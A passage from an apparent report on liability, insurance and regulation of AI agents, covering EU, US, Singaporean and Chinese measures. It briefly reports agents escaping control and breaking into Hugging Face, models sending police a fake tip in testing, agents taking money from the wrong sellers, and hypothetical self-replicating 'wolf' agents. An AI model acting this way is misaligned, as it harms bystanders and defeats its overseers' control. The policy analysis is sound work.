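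The directive addresses the kind of evidence problem that has slowed *Mobley*. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm the person suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

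A further presumption covers very complex products. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but an AI developer that can't explain its own agent's behaviour may find that difficult.

These rules would help many people, but not the timber yard or the carpenter. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The rules exclude property used only for work, data used professionally and purely financial losses. The yard's stock records are business data, and the carpenter's $900 is a purely financial loss. The directive would cover a householder whose agent deleted the family photos or turned off the heating until the pipes burst. Agents that buy, pay and book will mostly cause financial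 losses, and the victims will need a claim in contract, negligence or some other area of law.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments and can't by itself impose duties on companies. Courts there would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the directive.

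The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove, for businesses as well as consumers, through rules on disclosure and a presumption about causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European timber yard therefore has to rely on its own country's rules about fault.

### Whether ordinary law is enough

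Supporters of existing law can point to the decisions so far from a small tribunal in Canada, a regional court in Munich and a federal court in California. All three applied old rules to new technology, and none accepted that using software removes responsibility from the companies behind it. The California court told Workday there was no need to wait for new legislation. Schneier argues that excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing writers, lawyers and doctors with software.

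Senior American officials also favour liability over new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That is stricter than the negligence rule that usually applies, under which creators are liable only if they were careless and someone can prove it.

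The critics have a good point about cases where nobody was careless. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law". This can happen when an offence requires intent, the agent has no intent that the law recognises, and everyone behind it took reasonable care. Most ordinary failures don't fall into this gap, because somebody set a limit too high or left out a check. Members of Congress have proposed bills to close the gap, including one that would hold developers liable even if they had been careful.

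Long supply chains are a more common problem. In many places, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible and leave them to divide it among themselves, but she first has to prove that at least one of them is liable. That may be hard in the refund case, where the marketplace, the search company and the payment company may each have done what their contracts required. Frankfurt Kurnit expects chains of agents from different vendors to complicate matters considerably, but notes that such cases have not fully arrived.

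The decisions therefore support the optimists less than they seem to. Moffatt and the Munich publishers each had one obvious defendant and a clear record of what it had told people. *Mobley* is still undecided, and the Perplexity ruling was about access to a website. In none of the four cases has anyone yet had to pay for a loss caused by an AI agent's actions. Contract, agency and negligence law are flexible enough for courts to identify a responsible company in most cases. Victims' claims are more likely to fail because they can't get the records or because their loss is purely financial.

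Cost may stop them even earlier. A tribunal designed for small disputes decided Moffatt's case about 15 months after he talked to the chatbot. Mobley sued in 2023 and is still waiting for a decision on whether the software discriminated against him. For a $900 claim, a cheap tribunal that can order disclosure would probably help the carpenter more than a new theory of liability, if the losing company can pay.

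## Liability reform, insurance and the ability to pay

A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, but only up to the amount it expects to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs B. A firm that cares only about money gains by adding it when

B < p × q × min(L, A)

p is the amount by which the safeguard reduces the chance of harm, q is the chance that somebody traces the harm to the firm and wins a claim, L is the loss, and A is the value of the firm's assets. The formula uses the smaller of L and A because a firm can't pay more than it has.

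Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, and only one claim in five succeeds. The safeguard prevents $500,000 of expected harm but saves the developer only $100,000 in expected liability, even if the developer can pay in full, so the developer skips it. The developer would pay for the safeguard only if more than 60% of claims succeeded, or if courts awarded more than three times the loss in the cases that succeed.

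A start-up with $5 million in assets has even less reason to act. Its expected liability is $10,000, and would be only $50,000 if every claim succeeded. The marketplace has the money to repay the carpenter, but few people sue over $900. If its agent wrongly takes $900 from each of 1,000 sellers a year and 2% of them get the money back, the marketplace repays only $18,000 of the $900,000 it took, so it won't spend $100,000 on checking order numbers to avoid those repayments.

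The formula leaves out reputation, regulators and employees' reluctance to harm people, so real firms probably take more care than it predicts. Nobody knows q for AI agents, and the 20% is an assumption. The formula still helps to sort the proposed remedies, because changes to liability law mostly raise q, while insurance and bonds mostly raise A.

### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Under strict liability, the victim must prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. This helps most when the developer holds the evidence of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July based on this argument. It would extend strict liability for ultra-hazardous activities to the developers of the most powerful AI systems, but only for catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't help the carpenter.

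Strict liability also affects how many agents a firm uses. Suppose the marketplace's agents earn it $1 million a year but cause sellers $2 million in losses despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the marketplace owes nothing for those losses and keeps the agents running. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for them, so it would stop using the agents or give them safer work. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the rule would shift risk from society to companies that hope for vast revenues.

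The objection to strict liability is that a firm may pay for all the harm its agents do while earning only part of the benefit. If shoppers and sellers gain $3 million that the marketplace can't charge for, stopping the agents makes everyone worse off. Agents are too new for anyone to know how often this happens. The victim must also still prove which agent caused the loss, so q stays well below 100% wherever records are missing.

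A reversed burden of proof is a milder change. The company has to show that it was careful or lose the case. That gives the search company a reason to keep its logs, since a missing log would count against it. But a careful small firm with poor records may lose to a claimant with a weak case, while a large firm can afford to produce paperwork that looks good in court.

Either rule should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer can limit repeated requests for all its customers at once, but only the marketplace can lower its own refund limit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a model maker, a cloud provider, a deployer and a user may all share responsibility, and that open models make it harder still to divide. The maker of an open model may have no contract with, or income from, the business that built an agent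 on it.

Contracts can undo the way the law divides liability. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which would treat AI models as products, responds to developers that use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model. Most developers publish too little for customers to tell a safe agent from a risky one. Without that information, the smaller firms can't demand a lower price to match the risk they take on, so the developer may not pay for its risks that way either.

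### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules, as Bessent's remark to Congress suggests. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that the former White House adviser David Sacks takes the same view, and that Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Stanciuc adds that the warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

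This policy can work only if victims can win their claims. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against causing harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a Targeted News Service release. 葉 (2026) describes its main terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have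 known, that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The bill would narrow the gap in liability that arises when an agent hacks without any intent that the law recognises. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, so this isn't strict liability. Any agent that writes good code can probably also hack to some extent, so most leading developers would meet the knowledge test, and cases would depend on what counts as "reasonable". Murphy has said executives could go to prison, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, and courts may hesitate to jail people for something close to carelessness.

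Hawley defends the bill by arguing that agents are products, and that anyone who makes one recklessly should be held responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China.

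Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified before the Senate subcommittee, thought existing consumer protection and tort law could already support civil claims. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm suggested going further by letting consumers sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability for serious injury or death. LaCasse describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as planned, whereas Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced.

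Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties, such as the carpenter, to sue. The act is a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill, according to Trahan's Targeted News Service release of 7 October.

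The most important detail for the carpenter is whether the final text counts purely financial loss as harm. The focus on developers is also a weakness. If a developer must pay when a marketplace sets a foolish refund limit, the marketplace has less reason to set a sensible one, unless the developer can recover the money from it by contract.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, divides responsibility more carefully. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one, and that states could pass stronger laws. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation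 Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). They could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, so a victim could still pursue the deployer if the developer had disappeared or run out of money. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *AI LEAD Act*, also has a section against unconscionable limits on liability in contracts.

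| Proposal | Who could be liable | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | A defect, which a court may infer, or another product claim | Bill, 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | For operators, knowledge. For developers, missing safeguards and a risk they should have known about | Announced October 2026 |
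| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by an agent, even if the developer was careful | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Developers of the most powerful systems | Catastrophic harm | Model text, July 2026 |

Strict liability has some Republican support too. A March 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, but it would also override state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

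### Dogs, foxes and wolves

All of these proposals assume that there is a developer or operator to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have a framework that also covers agents with no one to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes this "canine agentic framework", which sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. It draws on animal law in medieval England, where people kept dogs for work, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, put up with foxes and hunted down wolves.

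| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian", such as New York City's chatbot that gave businesses wrong legal advice | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents by themselves |

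The owner of a "Pomeranian" AI system corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it hurts. "Pit bull" systems need closer regulation, but hospitals and manufacturers can still be liable for them. The law would mostly tolerate "foxes", though a creator could be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Regulators might struggle to hold anyone to account for "wolves" under existing law.

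The scheme usefully separates cases where compensation is realistic from cases where only prevention can help. But it combines two questions in one column, because the Harvard group also uses "domestication" to mean how well a system responds to whoever uses it. Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. Those agents had escaped control, but they still had an owner, and everyone knew who it was.

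English law had separate rules for escaped animals. The keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did, however careful he had been, while the keeper of a dog was liable only if he knew it was dangerous. Applied to agents, this would mean strict liability for companies that run the most powerful systems, while the carpenter would be liable only once she had some warning that her agent was dangerous. An agent's class can also change from one day to the next. The marketplace's agent poses little danger while it answers questions about delivery times, but much more once it can take money from sellers.

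### Making the agent itself liable

Companies can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, even though they aren't human. If the law gave an AI agent the same status and the agent had a bank account, it could compensate anyone it harmed before anyone worked out which company was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could pay for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it.

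LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends a narrower status, in which agents would be "legal actors" with duties but no rights. The aim is to build agents that obey the law, which requires some way to tell when an agent has broken it. Courts generally can't judge whether an act was legal if the law doesn't recognise whoever did it. If two companies' agents agreed to fix prices, LawAI would want a court to be able to find that the agents themselves had broken competition law.

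Giving AI agents legal duties would help with acts that would be crimes if a person did them. But a duty doesn't give an agent any money, so anyone it harmed would still need somebody else to pay. A court could also get much of the same benefit without creating a new kind of legal actor, by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law and, if so, holding the agent's principal responsible.

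A legislature could instead combine personhood with required assets. If every agent had to hold $10,000, that would easily cover the carpenter's $900. But if the owner's liability ended with the agent's account, A in the $50 million example would fall to $10,000, and expected liability would drop from $100,000 to $20. The owner would have almost no reason to prevent the loss. Owners could abuse this limit much as people abuse shell companies.

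The law could avoid that by keeping the owner liable for the rest. The $10,000 is then a deposit, which a legislature can require without granting the agent personhood. Personhood would add most for an agent with no owner, but whoever releases such an agent is the least likely to fund its account. The case for full personhood as a way to compensate victims therefore looks weak.

### What insurance can do

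With a $50 million insurance policy, a start-up with $5 million in assets could pay for a $50 million loss. It would also have less reason to prevent the loss, so the insurer would have to provide an incentive through the policy's price and conditions.

The marketplace's 20 agents issue 2,880 refunds a day, or about 1.05 million a year. If one in 10,000 takes an average of $500 from the wrong seller and every victim claims, the insurer expects to pay about $53,000 a year and might charge $70,000 to cover its costs and profit. If checking order numbers prevents 80% of these errors, the premium could fall to about $14,000, so the marketplace saves money if the check costs less than $56,000 a year. The insurer can also refuse to cover an agent that has no spending cap or no stop control. After the ransomware losses of around 2020, many cyber insurers similarly began to require stronger logins.

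Insurers, though, pay only for harm that leads to a successful claim. If only one victim in five gets compensation, the same check saves the marketplace about $11,000, which may be too little for the marketplace to run it. Insurance therefore can't make up for a legal system in which victims rarely win. Insurers also base prices on past claims, which are a poor guide when new models come out every few months. Some insurers may compete for customers by asking fewer questions.

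Among ordinary policies, professional liability insurance is the best fit for a wrong refund because it covers financial losses from mistakes in a service. General liability insurance usually covers injury and damaged property rather than money taken from a seller's balance. Cyber insurance covers break-ins, but the marketplace's agent used valid credentials.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from liability policies. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley, Great American and AIG asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them. Berkley's draft exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm that already uses an agent could therefore lose cover for the agent's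 actions when it next renews its policy.

Specialist insurance fills some of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a safety standard for agents, audits against it and offers insurance alongside the audits. Its approach comes closest to using insurance to require safeguards. An insurer that passes a bad agent has to pay for the damage the agent causes, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than TRUSTe had when it certified privacy policies.

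### Compulsory cover, bonds and funds

The firms least able to pay damages are the least likely to buy insurance, so a legislature might make it compulsory, as most countries do for cars. The amount of cover required should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that buys timber for a carpenter, with $600 on its card, needs very little.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring the largest risks. Each American plant carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law caps what they owe, which removes the incentive to prevent losses above the cap.

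With a bond, the deployer either sets aside money that victims can claim or pays a bonding company to guarantee it. Unlike an insurer, a bonding company that pays a victim can demand the money back from the deployer, so the deployer still has a reason to be careful. A cash deposit of $1,000 for each of 10 million agents would tie up $10 billion, whereas a guarantee at 2% a year would cost $20 per agent annually. The bonding company would want to know who it was guaranteeing, so a bond would also encourage people to register their agents.

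Some victims will never find out whose agent harmed them, or will find that its owner has no money. A compensation fund financed by a levy on agents could pay them. Britain has a similar scheme, financed by motor insurers, for people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. At the rate of use assumed earlier, 10 million agents produce 200,000 disputes a day if people dispute one action in 1,000. If half of those disputes are justified and the average loss is $50, the fund would pay out about $1.8 billion a year, which requires an annual levy of about $183 per agent. If people dispute only one action in 100,000, the levy falls below $2.

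A flat levy makes careful firms pay for careless ones, so the fund could charge more to developers whose agents cause more claims. It could also sue the companies responsible once it identifies them, and it would be better able to sue than the carpenter because it could combine thousands of $900 claims. But easy payments attract fraud, and a fund that investigates every claim thoroughly will soon have the same backlog as the courts.

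The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls for more research into combining several approaches to liability for agents. One plausible combination is strict liability for the developer or deployer that controls the cause of the harm, compulsory insurance to make sure it can pay, and a small fund for the remaining cases.

### When millions of agents fail together

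Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Suppose 10 million agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer expects 1,000 losses, or $1 million, and the total will typically be within about $32,000 of that. With $1.1 million in premiums and no other funds, the insurer can almost certainly pay.

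Now suppose all the agents run on one model, and there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a faulty update makes them all fail. The expected annual loss is still $1 million. Nearly every year there are no losses, but in a year when the agents all fail, losses come to $10 billion, or about 9,000 years of premiums.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. For N agents that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

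N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents. With a correlation of only 1%, the typical deviation rises from $32,000 to about $10 million, ten times the expected loss. More customers make no difference to this ratio if their agents share the same faults.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used agents, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. An insurer can limit what it pays for any one event, pass some of the risk to other insurers, or spread its coverage across agents that run on different models. Using different models gives only limited protection, since they can share faults. A government could promise to cover losses above a certain amount, as the United States does for terrorism,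 but taxpayers would then carry a risk that developers had created.

Releasing updates in stages would probably be cheaper. If a developer gives a new version to 1% of its agents for a week and finds the fault in that time, the loss is $100 million instead of $10 billion. Deployers usually can't arrange a staged release, which is a good argument for making developers liable for faults that affect every copy of a model, and deployers liable for the permissions they choose.

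Some losses would exceed anything a company or its insurers could pay. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A 2024 law paper by Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller incidents that could have become disasters. A developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. If one in 1,000 similar incidents would cause $1 trillion of harm, each carries an expected loss of $1 billion, even if the actual damage is $1 million. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and $1 billion would be a thousand times the compensation in this example.

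## Government rules for agents and outside audits

Compensation works badly when a loss is too large for anyone to pay or too small for anyone to sue over, like the carpenter's $900. A government can act earlier and could require the marketplace to match each refund to the right seller, keep records that the carpenter can see, or let an outsider test the agent before it handles anyone's money.

Singapore published advice on agents in January 2026, and three Chinese government bodies issued a policy document on them in May. The EU's AI Act covers agents along with other AI systems. In the United States, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter legislation in November. Of these five measures and proposals, only the AI Act is a law with fines of its own, and its most important duties for agents start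 in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Limit, test and monitor agents, assign responsibility, inform users | The organisation itself | None under the framework |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Government departments; companies only through other rules | Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors; self-assessment elsewhere | Regulators in sensitive sectors; companies, platforms and industry bodies elsewhere | None of its own; other Chinese laws apply |
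| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep logs, manage risks, provide human oversight | Mostly the developer before sale; national authorities afterwards | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Form safety teams, hire auditors, set control standards | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its board | None |
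| Amodei's proposals | Developers of the most advanced models, if Congress agreed | Assess risks, accept outside testing, wait between some models | Outside evaluators, including some inside the companies | The government could block risky training |

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched the country's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents and stresses that humans are ultimately accountable.

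IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four "dimensions". The first is to assess the risks and limit them before deployment. The marketplace would ask how much harm a wrong refund could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent needs. The second is to make people accountable by dividing duties and deciding which actions need human approval. The third is to use technical controls, including tests before launch, a gradual release and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is to make sure users know what the agent can do and what they remain responsible for.

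Some of the advice is specific enough to have prevented the $900 mistake. IMDA recommends human checkpoints for irreversible actions, including payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A refund ten times the price of the lamp is similarly unusual. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale, and suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Tracking response times would soon reveal a clerk who has ten seconds per refund.

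The framework illustrates this with a case study of Dayos, a business software company that replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case study shows that the method is workable but not whether it is safe.

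IMDA divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, companies that build agent systems on those platforms, tool suppliers, deployers and end users. Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. They should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and ask suppliers for records of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier refuses, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less access. Within the deployer's organization, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and employees follow the rules and report faults.

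This division makes sense for a bank, which can refuse to buy from a secretive supplier. But a one-person workshop can't negotiate with OpenAI, so its only real choice is to give the agent less access.

Under the framework, as with DeBardeleben's structural trust, each organisation decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the carpenter cannot challenge the marketplace's judgement. The framework might still help her indirectly. A court deciding whether the marketplace took reasonable care has few industry standards to go by, and a government's published advice is an obvious place to look. For example, IMDA warns against using OpenClaw as it comes for systems that handle financial transactions. Researchers in Shapira and colleagues' study manipulated that software easily, and a company that ignored IMDA's advice would have trouble arguing that nobody had warned it.

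### What China's Implementation Opinions require

China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents on 8 May 2026. Descriptions of their status differ. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups them with two other "regulatory developments" that China introduced in July, which could suggest they are binding rules with a July start date.

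The official text, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, supports Xinhua's description. It has no start date or fines, and it places no binding duty on any defined group of companies. Most of it sets tasks for government departments, often with verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "guide". An official of the internet regulator said the three bodies would next improve "supporting policies". The Opinions have been government policy since 8 May, but a company can't violate them as it can a law.

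China's interim measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July, are separate from the rules on agents. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom agents in their chatbots as that date approached. Both companies called the discontinued features agents, though many were chatbot characters, so the two sets of rules are easy to confuse. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that some users objected because they had relied on theirs for long-term companionship.

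The Opinions call for clear boundaries between three categories of decision: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users should always have the right to know what an agent does on its own and the final say over it. The text doesn't assign any specific decision to a category. For the carpenter's timber-buying agent, changing a supplier's bank details might belong in the first, ordering $550 of cut oak in the second, and comparing prices in the third.

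These tiers protect users. In the refund case, the user was the shopper, who wanted the money and would have had the final say. To protect the carpenter, a rule would have to give some authority to the person whose money the agent takes.

A separate set of tiers depends on where a company uses the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to apply measures such as filing, testing and recall. Filing means giving the authorities information about a product, as Chinese companies already do for many generative AI models. Recall would probably mean switching off a faulty version everywhere. If one bad update made millions of agents fail together, regulators would want this measure most. For lower-risk uses such as office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

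The text doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects strict treatment for agents in finance, healthcare, government services and the courts. A marketplace's refund agent could count as either finance or ordinary customer service, and that classification determines whether a regulator or the marketplace checks the agent.

Self-regulation has already begun. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a "self-discipline convention" on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the group. The convention's eight measures include verification of agents, stronger security and protection of users' data, but also faster deployment of agents in industry. The Opinions also combine safeguards with promotion, and they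 name 19 uses to promote. The internet regulator presents them as part of a plan with a 2027 target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). A regulator with that target has a reason to be lenient about faults if acting on them would slow adoption.

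HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. Neither country's document gives the carpenter a claim against anyone, but China's is more likely to become law. It supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI law, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

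### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers them because it defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A company's duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, mark exams or control critical infrastructure.

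An agent that rejects job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that pays refunds for a marketplace almost certainly isn't, even if it can take $1,000 from a stranger. The list reflects the kinds of decision that worried legislators before agents were common, and it depends little on how much an agent can do without asking.

Developers of high-risk systems ("providers" in the Act) must build in automatic logging, and developers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough for the carpenter, who noticed her loss within days, but not for a job applicant like Mobley, whose case took years to reach the stage where logs mattered. The Act specifies the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but leaves most of their content to technical standards. A developer could record every decision its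 agent makes and still omit what a sub-agent from another company received.

The Act's rules on human oversight address several of the problems with the marketplace's clerk. The developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. But the Act sets no maximum number of decisions per person, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether one clerk for 2,880 decisions a day counts as effective oversight.

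A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If a company buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to choose which applicants to interview, the Act treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system. This rule stops the developer and the deployer from each assuming that the other has done the tests. A small firm may not expect these duties if it only typed an instruction into a product it rents for $20 a month.

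A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A victim can complain to the national authority, but any fine goes to the state rather than compensating her.

The high-risk duties were all due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Technical standards were running late, so companies could fairly complain that they didn't know exactly how to comply. But the delay means that the agents now reaching millions of people will have been in use for more than a year before the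 first of these duties begins. This delay does not apply to a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Data protection authorities have acted sooner. France's regulator, the CNIL, has published a note on agents and data protection, and its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. These authorities enforce laws that already apply, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in France and Spain. Under that regulation, people who face a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can usually demand that a human review it. If the carpenter worked in France, she could argue that taking $900 from her balance was such a decision. A regulator might think the effect too small, but this is the most direct help any of these rules offers her.

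### The White House Accord

The US government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to Newsday, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. The Accord followed on 29 September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees it.

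The Accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that they will announce by the same date how they plan to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a risk of agents, since a model without tools can't access such systems. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by then.

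The dates improve on the earlier White House commitments that Wang and colleagues studied, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The standards due in January are internal, so each company can decide how demanding to make them. Companies also face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

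A company could face a penalty for deception under other laws if it told customers that an auditor had approved its agent when none had.

The Accord covers the developers of advanced models and some of their suppliers. The marketplace, the search company and the payment company haven't signed it.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

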